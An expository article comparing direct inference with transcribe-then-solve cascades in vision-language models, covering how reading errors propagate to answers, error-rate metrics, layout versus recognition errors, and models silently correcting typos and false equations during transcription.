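# Transcribe-then-solve pipelines and direct inference in vision-language models: how reading errors reach the answer

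## What are the two ways to answer a question that arrives as an image?

A vision-language model is a program that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models in two ways to answer questions that exist only as images, such as a scanned page, a chart or a photograph of a homework sheet. In direct inference, the model receives the image and answers in one call (one request and one response). In a cascade, or transcribe-then-solve pipeline, one call turns the image into text and a separate call solves the problem from that text. A model can answer a question correctly under one design and fail under the other, and researchers disagree about why.

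A homework app can use a model to solve a photographed problem, such as the printed line "Solve 2x² + 3 = 53", in two ways. Under direct inference, the app sends the model the photograph with an instruction to solve the problem. The model writes out its working (subtract 3, halve, take the square root) and ends with x = 5 or x = −5. Under the cascade, the app sends the same photograph but asks only for the text. The model returns a transcript, the string "Solve 2x^2 + 3 = 53", in which the caret marks the exponent. The app then sends the transcript without the photograph in a second call, and the model solves it like any typed problem. The model or program that writes the transcript is the reader, and the model that answers from it is the solver. One model can do both jobs.

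Suppose the reader drops the exponent 2. The solver then receives "Solve 2x + 3 = 53", does the algebra correctly and returns 25. Nothing in its input shows that an exponent is missing. *VisTIRA* (Khaki, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which draws on about 303,000 real homework images, describes this kind of failure, in which one wrong exponent changes all the algebra after it. In direct inference, the model can also misread the exponent, and unless it restates the problem in its working, it leaves no transcript in which a person could spot the mistake.

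### How an image gets into a language model

A language model operates on tokens, short pieces of text that it represents as lists of numbers, and an image has to take the same form before the model can use it. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text recognition, describes the usual three parts of a vision-language model. A vision encoder turns the image into visual tokens, a projector maps those tokens into the number space the language model uses for words, and the language model generates text from them.

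Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba that several studies in this field use, shows the arithmetic. Its encoder divides the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and computes a list of features for each. A small network then compresses every two-by-two block of features into one token, as the Qwen team explains in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). For an image H pixels high and W pixels wide, *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark of long texts stored as images, gives the number of tokens as

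H × W / (16 × 16 × 4)

A photograph of 896 by 896 pixels is split into 3,136 squares, which become 784 tokens. The algebra line has 19 characters when typed and needs at most 19 tokens. Each image token covers an area of 32 by 32 pixels, so in a photograph of a whole sheet the raised 2 may fill only a corner of one token's area. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three depths of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model, which helps preserve low-level visual detail.

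Some vision-language models have no separate vision encoder and feed image patches and words into a single network. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) describes a line of these models, from Fuyu to its own NEO-ov.

To get a transcription, the app changes the instruction, and the same model writes out the text. Models can do this because developers train them to. The Qwen team, for example, collected 30 million samples for optical character recognition (OCR, the machine reading of text), synthesised roughly 30 million more in other languages, and added some 7 million documents. Li and colleagues define a faithful transcription as one that reconstructs all the text, notation and structure visible in the image and contains only what a person could verify there. The task does not include answering the question.

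### Variants of the two designs

Ontalvilla, Ormazabal and Azkune (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities*, compare direct inference with a cascade that makes two calls to the same model, and ask for step-by-step reasoning in both. Because both methods use the same model, a higher score for the cascade cannot come from another model's skill. Most experiments of this kind use rendered text, a text-only problem drawn as an image, so that the same content exists in both forms. The modality gap is the drop in accuracy when the content arrives as an image instead of text. Rendered text also comes with a gold transcript, the known correct text of the image. Ontalvilla and colleagues give this transcript to the solver to measure its accuracy with perfect reading, and call this the oracle condition.

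Direct inference takes two forms. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests both. In one, the model receives the instruction as text alongside the image. In the other, the image contains both the question and the instruction, so the model receives no typed text.

One-call transcription sits between direct inference and the cascade. A single prompt asks the model to write out the text and then solve, so the model can draw on both the image tokens and its own transcript as it solves. The transcript and the solution also share one response and its length limit. That limit hardly matters for a single equation, but it matters a great deal for long recordings and papers. In *Transcribe, Then Reason*, Li and Shi (2026) asked models to transcribe and review such material in one call, and the models often cut the review short or spent their whole output on the transcript.

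A cascade can also use an external reader, a different program from the solver. Khaki and colleagues ran DeepSeek-OCR, a model specialised in reading, and passed its output to Qwen2.5-VL-7B or GPT-5. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) likewise uses external OCR systems as readers. Developers can then choose the reader and the solver separately, and the solver need not accept images. However, comparisons with direct inference become harder to interpret, because a gain may come from a better reader and not from any advantage of text.

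Finally, the solver can receive both the image and the transcript, so in principle it can check one against the other and recover what the transcript left out. Khaki et al. and Li and Shi both test this variant alongside the transcript-only cascade. It has an obvious use when the picture contains part of the problem, as in *GSM8K-V* (2025), a set of school word problems told in drawings, where accuracy was very low with OCR output alone.

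### Counting the errors in a transcript

Evaluators score a transcript by counting the smallest number of insertions (I), deletions (D) and substitutions (S) that turn it into the correct text. The character error rate divides that count by the number of characters N in the correct text:

character error rate = (I + D + S) / N

The word error rate applies the same formula to whole words.

The correct text "Solve 2x^2 + 3 = 53" has 19 characters, counting spaces, and six words, counting each standalone sign as a word. The transcript "Solve 2x + 3 = 53" omits "^2", so its character error rate is 2/19, or about 10.5%, and its word error rate is 1/6, or about 17%. The transcript "So1ue 2x^2 + 3 = 53" has the same error rates because two characters in its first word are wrong. A solver would almost certainly still return the correct answers, 5 and −5, from the second transcript, but it would return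 25 from the first.

Both formulas give every character equal weight, but some characters affect the answer more than others. Sun and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.163 between the word error rate of their cascades and the accuracy of the answers. They suspect that a few critical symbols, such as operators and variable names, matter more than the average. The rate also depends on what the evaluator counts. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) count only letters and digits, so a transcript that flattened the exponent to "2x2" would be scored as perfect. They leave out problems written in LaTeX, the typesetting code for formulas, and report that counting mathematical symbols did not change their results. But an evaluator who applied the same rule to algebra homework would miss real errors.

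### Can a transcript be better than the image?

Li and Shi sum up a common intuition, which they go on to reject, as the belief that transcribing first "can only lose information". There is a theorem behind it. Call the answer y, the image x and the transcript z. The reader makes z from x alone, so z can depend on y only through x. By the data-processing inequality,

I(x; y) ≥ I(z; y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove a matching result about errors. When the task is to sort items into two classes, an ideal classifier, one that knows the true probabilities, does at least as well on the raw data as on any processed version. A tie is possible. A perfect transcript of the algebra line keeps everything that bears on the answer,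 while a transcript of a geometry figure may not. For an ideal solver, then, the cascade can at best draw level with direct inference.

No real model is an ideal solver, and the opposing intuition starts there. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates it with intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, yet they are of no use to someone who cannot decrypt them. The paper replaces mutual information with a measure that depends on who is doing the predicting. Choose a family V of predictors, standing for what a limited user can actually compute, and define

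I_V(x → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | x)

H_V is the lowest average prediction loss that any member of the family can reach, without x in the first term and with x in the second. Under this measure, a processed z can hold more usable information than the raw x. The data-processing inequality still holds for mutual information, which ignores how hard anything is to compute, so the 2020 paper overstates this result when it describes it as invalidating the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

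Turgeman and Tirer prove that the effect can occur even for a strong learner. Their classifier estimates the centres of two clouds of noisy points from a finite number of examples, then assigns each new point to the nearer centre. Projecting the points onto fewer dimensions while preserving the distance between the centres removes noise and lowers the error rate for any finite training set, though the advantage vanishes as the number of examples grows without limit. However, their classifier learns from the processed data and the proof does not cover text recognition, so it shows only that preprocessing can help a limited learner.

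The case for transcripts also depends on how vision-language models learn to reason. According to *Seeing Isn't Enough* (Lau, Nguyen and Low, 2026), their reasoning skill comes largely from training on text, which goes straight to the language model, whereas an image first passes through the encoder and the projector. A transcript may drop something, but it delivers the rest in the form on which the model learned to reason. Whether that outweighs the loss has to be tested, and the answer seems to vary by model. On text that the models could already recognise, Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, measured a clear advantage for the transcript in Qwen3-VL-8B, a small one in GPT-6.1 and none in Gemini 4.

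### From captions to Extract-Then-Answer

The cascade is the older design. Before language models accepted images, developers gave them a caption of the picture, or its OCR output, and had them answer from that. Document systems such as LayoutLM combined the text from a separate OCR stage with its position on the page and with visual features. Li and colleagues recount how the cost of that stage, and the errors it passed on, led to Donut, a model that produces structured output directly from the image. Researchers later used the cascade to test models that could already take images. In *Omni×R*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) drew 1,400 multiple-choice questions as black text on a white canvas. Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 69.9% on text to 36.3% on images. Their "Extract-Then-Answer" prompt, which takes two calls to the same model, raised it to 68.1%. On 100 questions from real educational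 videos, the same method did not change that model's 65% score on images. Later tests by van Sprang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues found that transcribing first helps some models and hurts others.

### Why the design matters for measurement

Suppose a model answers 25 to the photographed problem. It may have missed the exponent and solved 2x + 3 = 53, or it may have read the line correctly and reached x² = 25 without taking the root. The first error is a reading failure, in which the model takes the wrong content from the image. The second is a reasoning failure, because the model has the right content but still reaches a wrong answer. A benchmark that marks only final answers gives both errors a score of zero.

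Lau and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks of visual reasoning typically mix perception and reasoning in this way. They add that many researchers blame perception by default and so focus on improving visual recognition, which would not help a model that read the exponent correctly but left out the root.

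## How does a transcription error become a wrong answer?

Suppose the reader in the homework app mistakes the plus sign in "Solve 2x² + 3 = 53" for a minus sign. The solver receives "Solve 2x^2 - 3 = 53". It adds 3 to both sides to get 2x² = 56, halves that to get x² = 28, and takes the root, which gives about 5.29 or −5.29. Every step is correct. If the solver checks its result by substituting 28 for x², the check succeeds, because 2 × 28 − 3 is 53. The check can't catch the misread sign because the solver has only the equation in the transcript.

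Mathematical notation makes this worse than ordinary prose would. A misread letter usually produces a non-word, such as "So1ue", which the solver can repair from its surroundings. A misread digit or operator usually produces another valid problem:

| What the reader does | Transcript | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the line correctly | 2x^2 + 3 = 53 | 5 and −5 |
| Takes the plus for a minus | 2x^2 - 3 = 53 | about 5.29 and −5.29 |
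| Takes the first 3 for an 8 | 2x^2 + 8 = 53 | about 4.74 and −4.74 |
| Drops the exponent | 2x + 3 = 53 | 25 |
| Swaps the last two digits | 2x^2 + 3 = 35 | 4 and −4 |
| Drops the last digit | 2x^2 + 3 = 5 | 1 and −1 |
| Takes a pencil mark for a minus | 2x^2 + 3 = -53 | no real solution |

The untidy decimals might make a teacher suspicious, since school problems tend to have tidy answers, but the swapped digits and the dropped digit lead to whole numbers that look as plausible as the right ones. The solver gets a clear sign of an error only when the damaged problem contradicts itself or its surroundings, as when an equation has no real solution or the result isn't among the multiple-choice options, and even then the contradiction doesn't show which symbol is wrong.

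A reading error can also cause a wrong answer in direct inference. *Reasoning-OCR* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o had to find the lowest total price for as many toy guns as a buyer could get with 50 dollars, with 20% off for two or more. The model misread a price in small type, 28.88, as 28.86. It added 24.97, subtracted the discount and answered 43.06 instead of 43.08. Its arithmetic was correct, but exact-match scoring gives the answer zero.

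### Where misreadings come from

He and colleagues single out small text and text that runs in several directions as weak points of recognition. Dense notation is small, and the position of its symbols also carries meaning. For example, a 2 is a factor or a digit when it sits on the line and an exponent when it is raised.

Photographs add their own problems. *MATHREAL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 2,000 school mathematics questions photographed with phones, drawn from 1.5 million uploads. Each image contains a question and a figure. Annotators marked 14 kinds of flaw, most of them on a scale from 0 to 3. Blur, bad exposure, shadow and glare lower the quality of the image. Other flaws change its geometry, as when the photograph is taken sideways, at a tilt or from an angle, or the page bends. The rest are marks that a reader should ignore or may struggle with, including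 handwriting, underlining and print showing through from the other side of the paper.

For 175 of these questions, the researchers also found a clean version of the image. OpenAI's o3 answered 40.7% correctly from the photographs and 53.1% from the clean images. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.3% on both, and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro scored three points higher on the photographs. Feng and colleagues suggest that ByteDance trained the model's vision component on real phone pictures. Rotation lowered Claude Sonnet 4's strict accuracy (which requires every part of an answer to be right) by about 25 points in thinking mode, but had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. So the number of misreadings depends on the photograph's flaws and, to a large extent, on whether the model was trained on similar pictures.

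Misread text caused a small share of the wrong answers that Feng and colleagues examined. They sorted 100 failures from each of two strong models, Doubao and Gemini, and attributed 16% of Doubao's and 14% of Gemini's to misread text, 25% and 33% to misread figures, and 40% and 36% to faulty reasoning.

### The accuracy of a cascade

A simple formula connects the quality of the reader to the quality of the answers. Let q be the share of transcripts that are usable, meaning that they preserve everything the question needs. Let a1 be the solver's accuracy on those transcripts and a0 its accuracy on the damaged ones. Then

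cascade accuracy = q × a1 + (1 − q) × a0

Take a hypothetical solver with a1 = 0.8 and a0 = 0.3, and suppose that direct inference gets 0.72 on the same problems. With q = 0.9, the cascade gets 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75 and wins. With q = 0.8, it gets 0.64 + 0.06 = 0.70 and loses. If d is the accuracy of direct inference, and a1 is higher than a0, the cascade wins only if

q > (d − a0) / (a1 − a0)

which here is 0.42 / 0.5 = 0.84. If direct inference scores above a1, no reader is good enough.

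The threshold also depends on a0, the solver's accuracy on damaged transcripts. If a0 were close to zero, the reader would have to be right 90% of the time. If the solver still got half of the damaged problems right, the reader would only have to be right 73% of the time. The solver can get the right answer from a damaged transcript when the error doesn't affect the solution, when the solver repairs the error from context, or when it picks the right option by luck.

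Evidence on a0 is thin. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025) write in an appendix to *OCR-Reasoning Benchmark* that language models "generally struggle" to answer correctly when the OCR text contains errors. They illustrate this with a failure by o3-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model, but give no count. In their main results, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, scored 26.5% with only OCR text, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 36.2% with the images. The 9.7-point gap doesn't give a value for a0, because the models differ and the transcripts lose layout as well as characters.

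The equation is exact when a1 and a0 are measured on the problems that the reader actually got right and wrong, but those two groups may differ in difficulty. A problem with fractions inside exponents is harder to read than a line of arithmetic, and probably harder to solve too. In that case, part of the difference between a1 and a0 would exist even with perfect reading. To isolate the effect of reading errors, an evaluator can give the solver the gold transcripts of the misread problems and see how many it now solves.

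### How rare errors add up

A reader that gets 99.5% of symbols right sounds safe. But a problem may contain many symbols that all have to be right, and the chance of that shrinks with each one. If each critical symbol has an error rate p and errors are independent, a problem with n of them comes through intact with probability

q = (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.005 and n = 40, q is about 0.82. This is just below the threshold of 0.84 in the example above, so the cascade would score about 0.71, slightly less than direct inference. With 10 critical symbols q would be 0.95, and with 100 it would be 0.61.

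The assumption that errors are independent is often false. Blur or glare affects a whole region of a page, and a reader that misses one raised exponent will probably miss the next. If the average error rate is still 0.5%, but all the errors fall on the one photograph in twenty that is badly blurred, the reader gets 10% of the symbols in that photograph wrong. Only about 1.5% of blurred problems with 40 critical symbols are then transcribed correctly, but the other 95% of problems have perfect transcripts. The share of usable transcripts is therefore about 0.95, compared with 0.82 if the errors were independent.

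At the same average error rate, errors clustered in a few transcripts spoil fewer problems than errors scattered across many. Clustered errors are also easier to deal with, because an app can detect a blurred photograph and ask the user to retake it. Scattered errors in otherwise clean transcripts give no such signal, and they are even harder to spot when the transcriber is a language model that tends to write plausible text.

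### Why the average error rate is a poor guide

In Sun and colleagues' tests, a reader's word error rate was a poor predictor of its cascade's accuracy. The correlation of 0.163 mentioned earlier, measured across all their models and tasks, accounts for less than 3% of the variation in accuracy. It is also positive, but it would be negative if more errors meant fewer right answers.

Character error rate may be only weakly linked to answer accuracy because a few critical tokens determine the answer. In a hypothetical example, two readers transcribe a 400-character word problem. Reader A makes eight mistakes, all in the letters of ordinary words, for a character error rate of 2%. Reader B makes two, both in a price, for a rate of 0.5%. Only Reader A's transcript leads to the right answer, because it has the correct price.

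Sun and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. A test would require marking the critical tokens in each problem and computing an error rate for those alone. The way they pooled the results could also produce a weak correlation. InternVL3-8B, run as a cascade, scored 90.5% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 33.3% on GPQA, whose questions are at graduate level. That gap almost certainly reflects the difficulty of the science more than the legibility of the questions, and such variation can hide any effect of reading accuracy.

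They also compared transcription errors with wrong answers question by question, which avoids this problem. Two models transcribed 50 questions from each of three datasets, set in a font that imitates handwriting. Word error rates ranged from 0.9% to 6.1%, and questions with more errors were not significantly more likely to get a wrong answer. However, 50 questions with so few errors can reveal only a strong link, and the answers came from direct inference, so no solver worked from the faulty transcripts.

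MathReal offers a rough comparison in the other direction. Feng and colleagues scored each model's transcripts with a measure that equally weights numbers and units, key terms, meaning, format, and edit distance. Numbers therefore count for much more than they do in a character error rate. They then had each model answer from the photograph plus its own transcript, and again from the photograph plus the correct question text. The gain from the correct text measures how much the model's reading errors hurt its answers.

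| Model | Reading score | Accuracy with own transcript (%) | Accuracy with correct text (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 35.6 | 9.7 | 45.8 | 36.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0 | 15.0 | 36.5 | 21.5 |
| o3 | 78.4 | 33.0 | 47.8 | 14.8 |
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro | 89.8 | 52.6 | 61.7 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 89.8 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 94.0 | 59.3 | 62.0 | 2.7 |

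Models that read very poorly clearly lost the most. Among the eight models with reading scores of 87 or more, the score did little to predict the gain, which ranged from 2 to 14 points. Two models with the same score of 89.8 gained 2.6 and 9.1 points. Because the models could still see the photograph, these figures probably understate the harm the errors would do in a pure cascade. An average reading score can therefore rule out a model that reads badly, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two that read well.

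### The same solver with different readers

A more direct way to measure the effect of misreading is to replace the reader while keeping the solver and the questions fixed. Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025) did this in *mmJEE-Eval*, a benchmark of 1,460 questions in English and Hindi from JEE Advanced, the entrance examination for India's leading technical institutes. Models normally receive the questions as screenshots. The experiment used the 190 questions from the 2025 examination.

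Each model answered from the full screenshot, from a screenshot with the diagrams cropped out, and from two transcripts. One came from Gemma 3 27B, an open vision-language model from Google, and the other from EasyOCR, an open-source program that often garbles complex formulas. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Solver | Full image | Image without diagrams | Gemma 3 transcript | EasyOCR transcript |
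|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.5 | 66.3 | 57.4 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 62.6 | 61.0 | 27.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.8 | 38.4 | 40.5 | 19.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30.6 | 26.3 | 33.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.4 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Gemini scored 66.3% without diagrams. The paper's commentary at one point presents this as the score once the diagrams "are restored", but its table and next paragraph both contradict that. The correction changes what the differences between the columns measure. Removing the diagrams lowered Gemini's score by 13 points. Replacing the cropped image with Gemma's transcript lowered it by another 9, and replacing Gemma's transcript with EasyOCR's lowered it by 26 more, so the worse reader accounted for more than half of the total loss. For GPT-5, Gemma's transcript was nearly as useful as the cropped image, while EasyOCR's lowered the score by 34 points.

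With the better reader, Gemma 3 fully recovers, but Llama 4 Maverick ends about three points below its score on the full image, and the smaller Llama 4 Scout six points below. Mukherjee and Ghosh also write that open models fully recover, which is not true of the two Llama models. With 190 questions, three points are about six questions, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

They conclude from the pattern that open models rely mainly on text, while the strongest models integrate text and image. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. In the cascade formula, each percentage point of usable transcripts adds (a1 − a0) percentage points of accuracy, so a bad reader lowers accuracy most for a solver that would otherwise succeed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores only slightly above random guessing, which gets 9.3% here, so its accuracy barely drops with EasyOCR transcripts.

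### Separating layout errors from recognition errors

EasyOCR's text could be wrong because the program misread symbols or because it put correctly read symbols in the wrong places. On a full page, an OCR program has to find the blocks of text (page parsing, or layout analysis) and recognise the characters in them. The character error rate doesn't separate errors in these two tasks. If a program recognises every character of a two-column page but puts the second column first, much of the page counts as wrong.

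Bourne, Simbeye and Nockels (2026), in *The Character Error Vector*, propose a measure that separates the two jobs. It ignores the order of the text and counts how often each character occurs, which gives a list of counts, or vector, for the page. Four such vectors are needed:

- Q counts the characters in the correct text.
- R counts the correct characters that fall inside the blocks the layout model found.
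- S* counts the characters the reader produces when it receives the correct blocks.
- S counts the characters it produces from the blocks the layout model found.

The distance between R and Q is the layout error, since R contains no misread characters. The distance between S* and Q is the recognition error, since S* uses the correct blocks. The distance between S and R measures how accurately the reader transcribes the blocks it actually gets, and the distance between S and Q is the total error. The parts don't add up to the total, so they can show whether layout or recognition is worse, but not what percentage of the error each one causes.

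One of the distances they use, called SpACER, is a close relative of the character error rate:

SpACER = (D + E) / 2C

E is the difference between the two counts for each character, added up over all characters. D is the number of characters by which the output falls short, and C is the number of characters in the correct text. For the algebra line without its "^2", E is 2, D is 2 and C is 19. SpACER is then 4/38, or about 10.5%, the same as the character error rate.

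Bourne and colleagues tried the method on 49 pages of *The Spiritualist*, a nineteenth-century newspaper with several columns and worn print. They tested several systems, including olmOCR, a vision-language model that handles layout and recognition together. Its total error on whole pages was about 0.106, but its recognition error was only 0.005 when it was given the correct blocks, so nearly all of the error came from layout. A developer who saw only the total might have wasted effort on training it to recognise letters. The best conventional pipelines, which use separate programs for layout and recognition, had a total error of 0.009.

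SpACER ignores character order, so a transcript that turns 53 into 35 has a SpACER of zero, but the solver answers 4. Ignoring order also hides errors across whole pages. Two small layout models drew a few huge boxes over the entire page, which gave them layout errors of only 0.001 because the boxes missed nothing. One of them, combined with the recognition program PaddleOCR, had the lowest total error in the study, even though the resulting text ran straight across the columns and mixed their sentences together.

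Bourne and colleagues detected this with a second score, which penalises boxes that cross from one block of text into another. Those two layout models scored 0.13 and 0.26, while the better ones scored about 0.85. A simple rule that uses both scores identified the pages where recognition was the main problem, with an F1 of 0.91 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). The rule needs the correct text of each page, so a developer can use it to choose and repair a reader, but a solver cannot use it to check a transcript it has just received.

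## What happens when the model corrects the text instead of copying it?

A vision-language model writes a transcript one token at a time. Each token depends on both the image and the language prior, the probabilities the model learned from large amounts of text. The prior usually helps, because most pages contain ordinary words and correct sums. But when a page contains a typo or an incorrect sum, the prior can outweigh the image, and the model then makes a silent correction, writing what would normally appear there.

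Suppose a student solving 2x² + 3 = 53 reaches 2x² = 50 and then writes x² = 35 by mistake. A model that transcribes the line as x² = 25 replaces the student's error with the correct step. The transcript then makes sense, so it lacks the odd result that sometimes follows from a misread sign. Comparing independent readings may not expose the change either, because a second model with a similar prior may also write 25. Standard OCR tests miss the problem because they use clean text, where the written word and the likely word are the same.

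### Altered words on printed pages

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, built a test in which the two differ. Their benchmark, FaithC4, has 1,455 single pages of web text: 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. They altered about 5% of the characters on each page, printed the result sharply and used the altered text as the gold transcript. They made three kinds of alteration:

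- Scrambling shuffles the letters inside a word, so "standard" becomes "sdanartd". Chinese has no spaces between words, so they left this one out there.
- Random substitution replaces every letter, giving "xkpmewqi".
- Visual substitution uses letters that look alike, giving "stsndord".

They then compared each system's word error rate on the altered pages with its rate on the originals. For English, the rises were:

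| Class | Systems | Rise in word error rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional OCR (Tesseract, docTR) | 2 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Vision-language models specialised in OCR | 5 | 0.1 to 3.4 |
| General-purpose vision-language models | 8 | 0.0 to 6.9 |

Lee and colleagues explain this order by the strength of each system's language prior, but their results do not fully fit that explanation. Gemini 3 Flash, which presumably has a much stronger language prior than the small open models, rose by at most 0.23 points, while InternVL3.5-4B rose by 6.9. Larger Qwen models also degraded no more than the 4-billion-parameter versions. The weight a model gives the image seems to matter as much as the strength of its prior.

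The researchers also checked what each system wrote when it got a scrambled word wrong. Tesseract, docTR and Gemini 3 Flash never restored the original word. Restorations made up 27% of the errors for Qwen3.5-4B and 58.63% for olmOCR-2, a model specialised in OCR. These figures are shares of the errors, though the paper sometimes describes them as shares of all altered words. Since olmOCR-2 got only 4.81% of the scrambled words wrong, it restored just under 3% of them, or roughly one per page.

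The alterations also caused errors in unaltered words. With scrambled words on the page, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the unaltered words rose from 0.40% to 2.93%, a factor of 7.3 and the largest rise among the general-purpose models. The rate rose about ninefold for olmOCR-2 and by a factor of 1.2 to 2.7 for traditional OCR. A few odd words can therefore make a model less reliable on the whole page, and its score on clean pages doesn't predict this. Qwen3.5-4B and Gemini 3 Flash had the same error rate on clean text, but their error rates on unaltered words rose by factors of 6.3 and 1.2, respectively.

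### Where rewriting happens inside the model

Lee and colleagues looked for the source of rewriting in Qwen3-VL-4B. They highlighted one word in yellow on each of 500 English pages and asked the model to read it in its original form and in each altered form. They recorded the model's internal state, the numbers that each of its 36 layers computes, just before it began to answer.

Up to layer 12, the model's state was almost identical whether or not the word was altered. From layer 16 on, the states for altered words moved away from the state for the original, most for random strings and least for scrambled words. The model restored the original word in 4.9% of cases with scrambled words and 6.0% of cases with visual alterations, but never for random strings, which resemble no real word. It restored 8 to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more.

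Of the 20 scrambled words that the model restored, 19 fell in the quarter of cases where the final state had moved least from the original. The paper gives the restoration rate for that quarter as 4.66%, but that is 19 as a share of all 409 scrambled words, and the rate within the quarter is about 19%. In some layers, the model gave the altered words up to twice as much attention as the originals, so it did not simply overlook them.

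This evidence is better at showing where the rewriting happens than at explaining it. The model chooses its first output token directly from the final layer's state, so finding that state close to the original is nearly the same as finding that the model is about to write the original word. The finding also rests on 20 cases in one small model.

### Ancient scripts and random strings

*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) tested five vision-language models and two traditional text-recognition programs on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. Neither group was clearly more accurate on real scans. In Greek, the best vision-language model, LightOnOCR-1B, had a median character error rate of 4.1%, the same as Kraken, a traditional program trained on similar editions.

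When the researchers rendered Greek text with altered characters, the median character error rate rose by 12.6 to 42.5 points for the vision-language models, compared with 2.8 for Kraken and 6.1 for Tesseract. The ranking was the same for Arabic. Shuffling whole words raised the Greek error rate by at most 0.6 points, so unfamiliar strings of letters cause far more errors than nonsensical sentences.

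These rises include every kind of error, and unfamiliar strings may be harder to read. To see whether the models were guessing, the researchers compared the probability of each output token with and without the image. The image contributed less when olmOCR-2 replaced a Greek word with another real word than when the model confused similar letters, which fits a guess from the prior. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern, so a fluent wrong word does not prove that the model made no use of the image.

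A model's language prior cannot help it read random text. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), precision on such text fell by 68 points for the smallest mode of DeepSeek-OCR and by 51 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but by only 4.9 for PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional pipeline.

Product codes are a practical case. Lee and colleagues had systems extract random ten-character codes from 150 real documents. Cascades reached a median F1 of 93.5%, against 68.6% for direct inference. However, every cascade used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its solver, while the direct models had at most about 4 billion parameters, so the gap can't be attributed to design alone.

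### Grading handwritten mathematics

Silent correction does the most harm when the task is to find mistakes. If the model corrects a student's error while transcribing, the grader sees correct work and gives full marks, and the student has no reason to complain.

In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 600 photographed solutions from two university courses. In a single call, the model transcribed the work and graded it against the instructor's rubric, a list of items to tick. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, agreed with the human graders on 95% of rubric items, and transcription failures caused 87% of its errors. It wrongly ticked an item 2.5 times as often as it wrongly left one unticked.

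One student uploaded a photograph, rotated by 90 degrees, that showed the projection of one vector onto another. The model noted the rotation but still judged all the computations correct and reported a final answer that matched the instructor's key, although that answer was not in the student's work. Levine and colleagues found that such inventions sometimes resembled the reference solution, which the prompt included. A separate reader that never receives the key could not copy from it, but Levine and colleagues chose a single call because earlier work had found it more accurate than two.

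Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, show that hallucinated answers like those on rotated pages also occur with clean images. They assembled false equations such as 37 × 9 = 533 from recorded pen strokes, so they knew every written digit. A repair is a transcript that gives the true equation, here 37 × 9 = 333.

Any reader sometimes takes a 5 for a 3, so a count of repairs alone proves little. The researchers therefore estimated how many repairs ordinary confusion would produce. They replaced the operator with a triangle, which leaves no sum to correct, and measured how often each reader took a written digit w for a digit v. Call that probability C[w, v]. When a reader misreads an equation but keeps the operator and the number of digits, the probability that it lands on the true equation by chance is

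q = ∏ C[wᵢ, tᵢ] / (1 − ∏ C[wᵢ, wᵢ])

where wᵢ are the written digits and tᵢ the digits of the true equation. The numerator is the chance of reading every digit as in the true equation, and the denominator is the chance of misreading at least one. Take a hypothetical reader that copies each digit correctly 99% of the time and reads a 5 as a 3 in 0.2% of cases. For 37 × 9 = 533, q is 0.0019 / 0.0585, or about 3%. Adding up q over all such misreadings gives the expected number of repairs.

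Each model read 300 false equations three times. The table shows some of the results.

| Reader | Repairs in 900 readings | Expected from confusion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 61 | 4.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 41 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 8 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 31 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

Nine of the ten open models made clearly more than twice the expected number of repairs, as did GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol made too few misreadings to judge. The rates are low, at 1 to 8% of readings. If 200 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the open models would correct 2 to 16 of them.

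When the models had to name only the altered digit, they mostly read it correctly from the same images, so misreading does not account for the corrections. When they gave the digit and then the whole equation in one reply, up to 13.7% of replies named the written digit but put the arithmetically correct one in the equation. The models rarely corrected false equations given as typed text, and none repaired more than 0.7% of them. When the researchers prevented Qwen3.5-9B from attending to the numbers being multiplied or added while it wrote the result, its repair rate fell from 29.7% to 7.0%. Much of the effect therefore depends on the model's access to those numbers.

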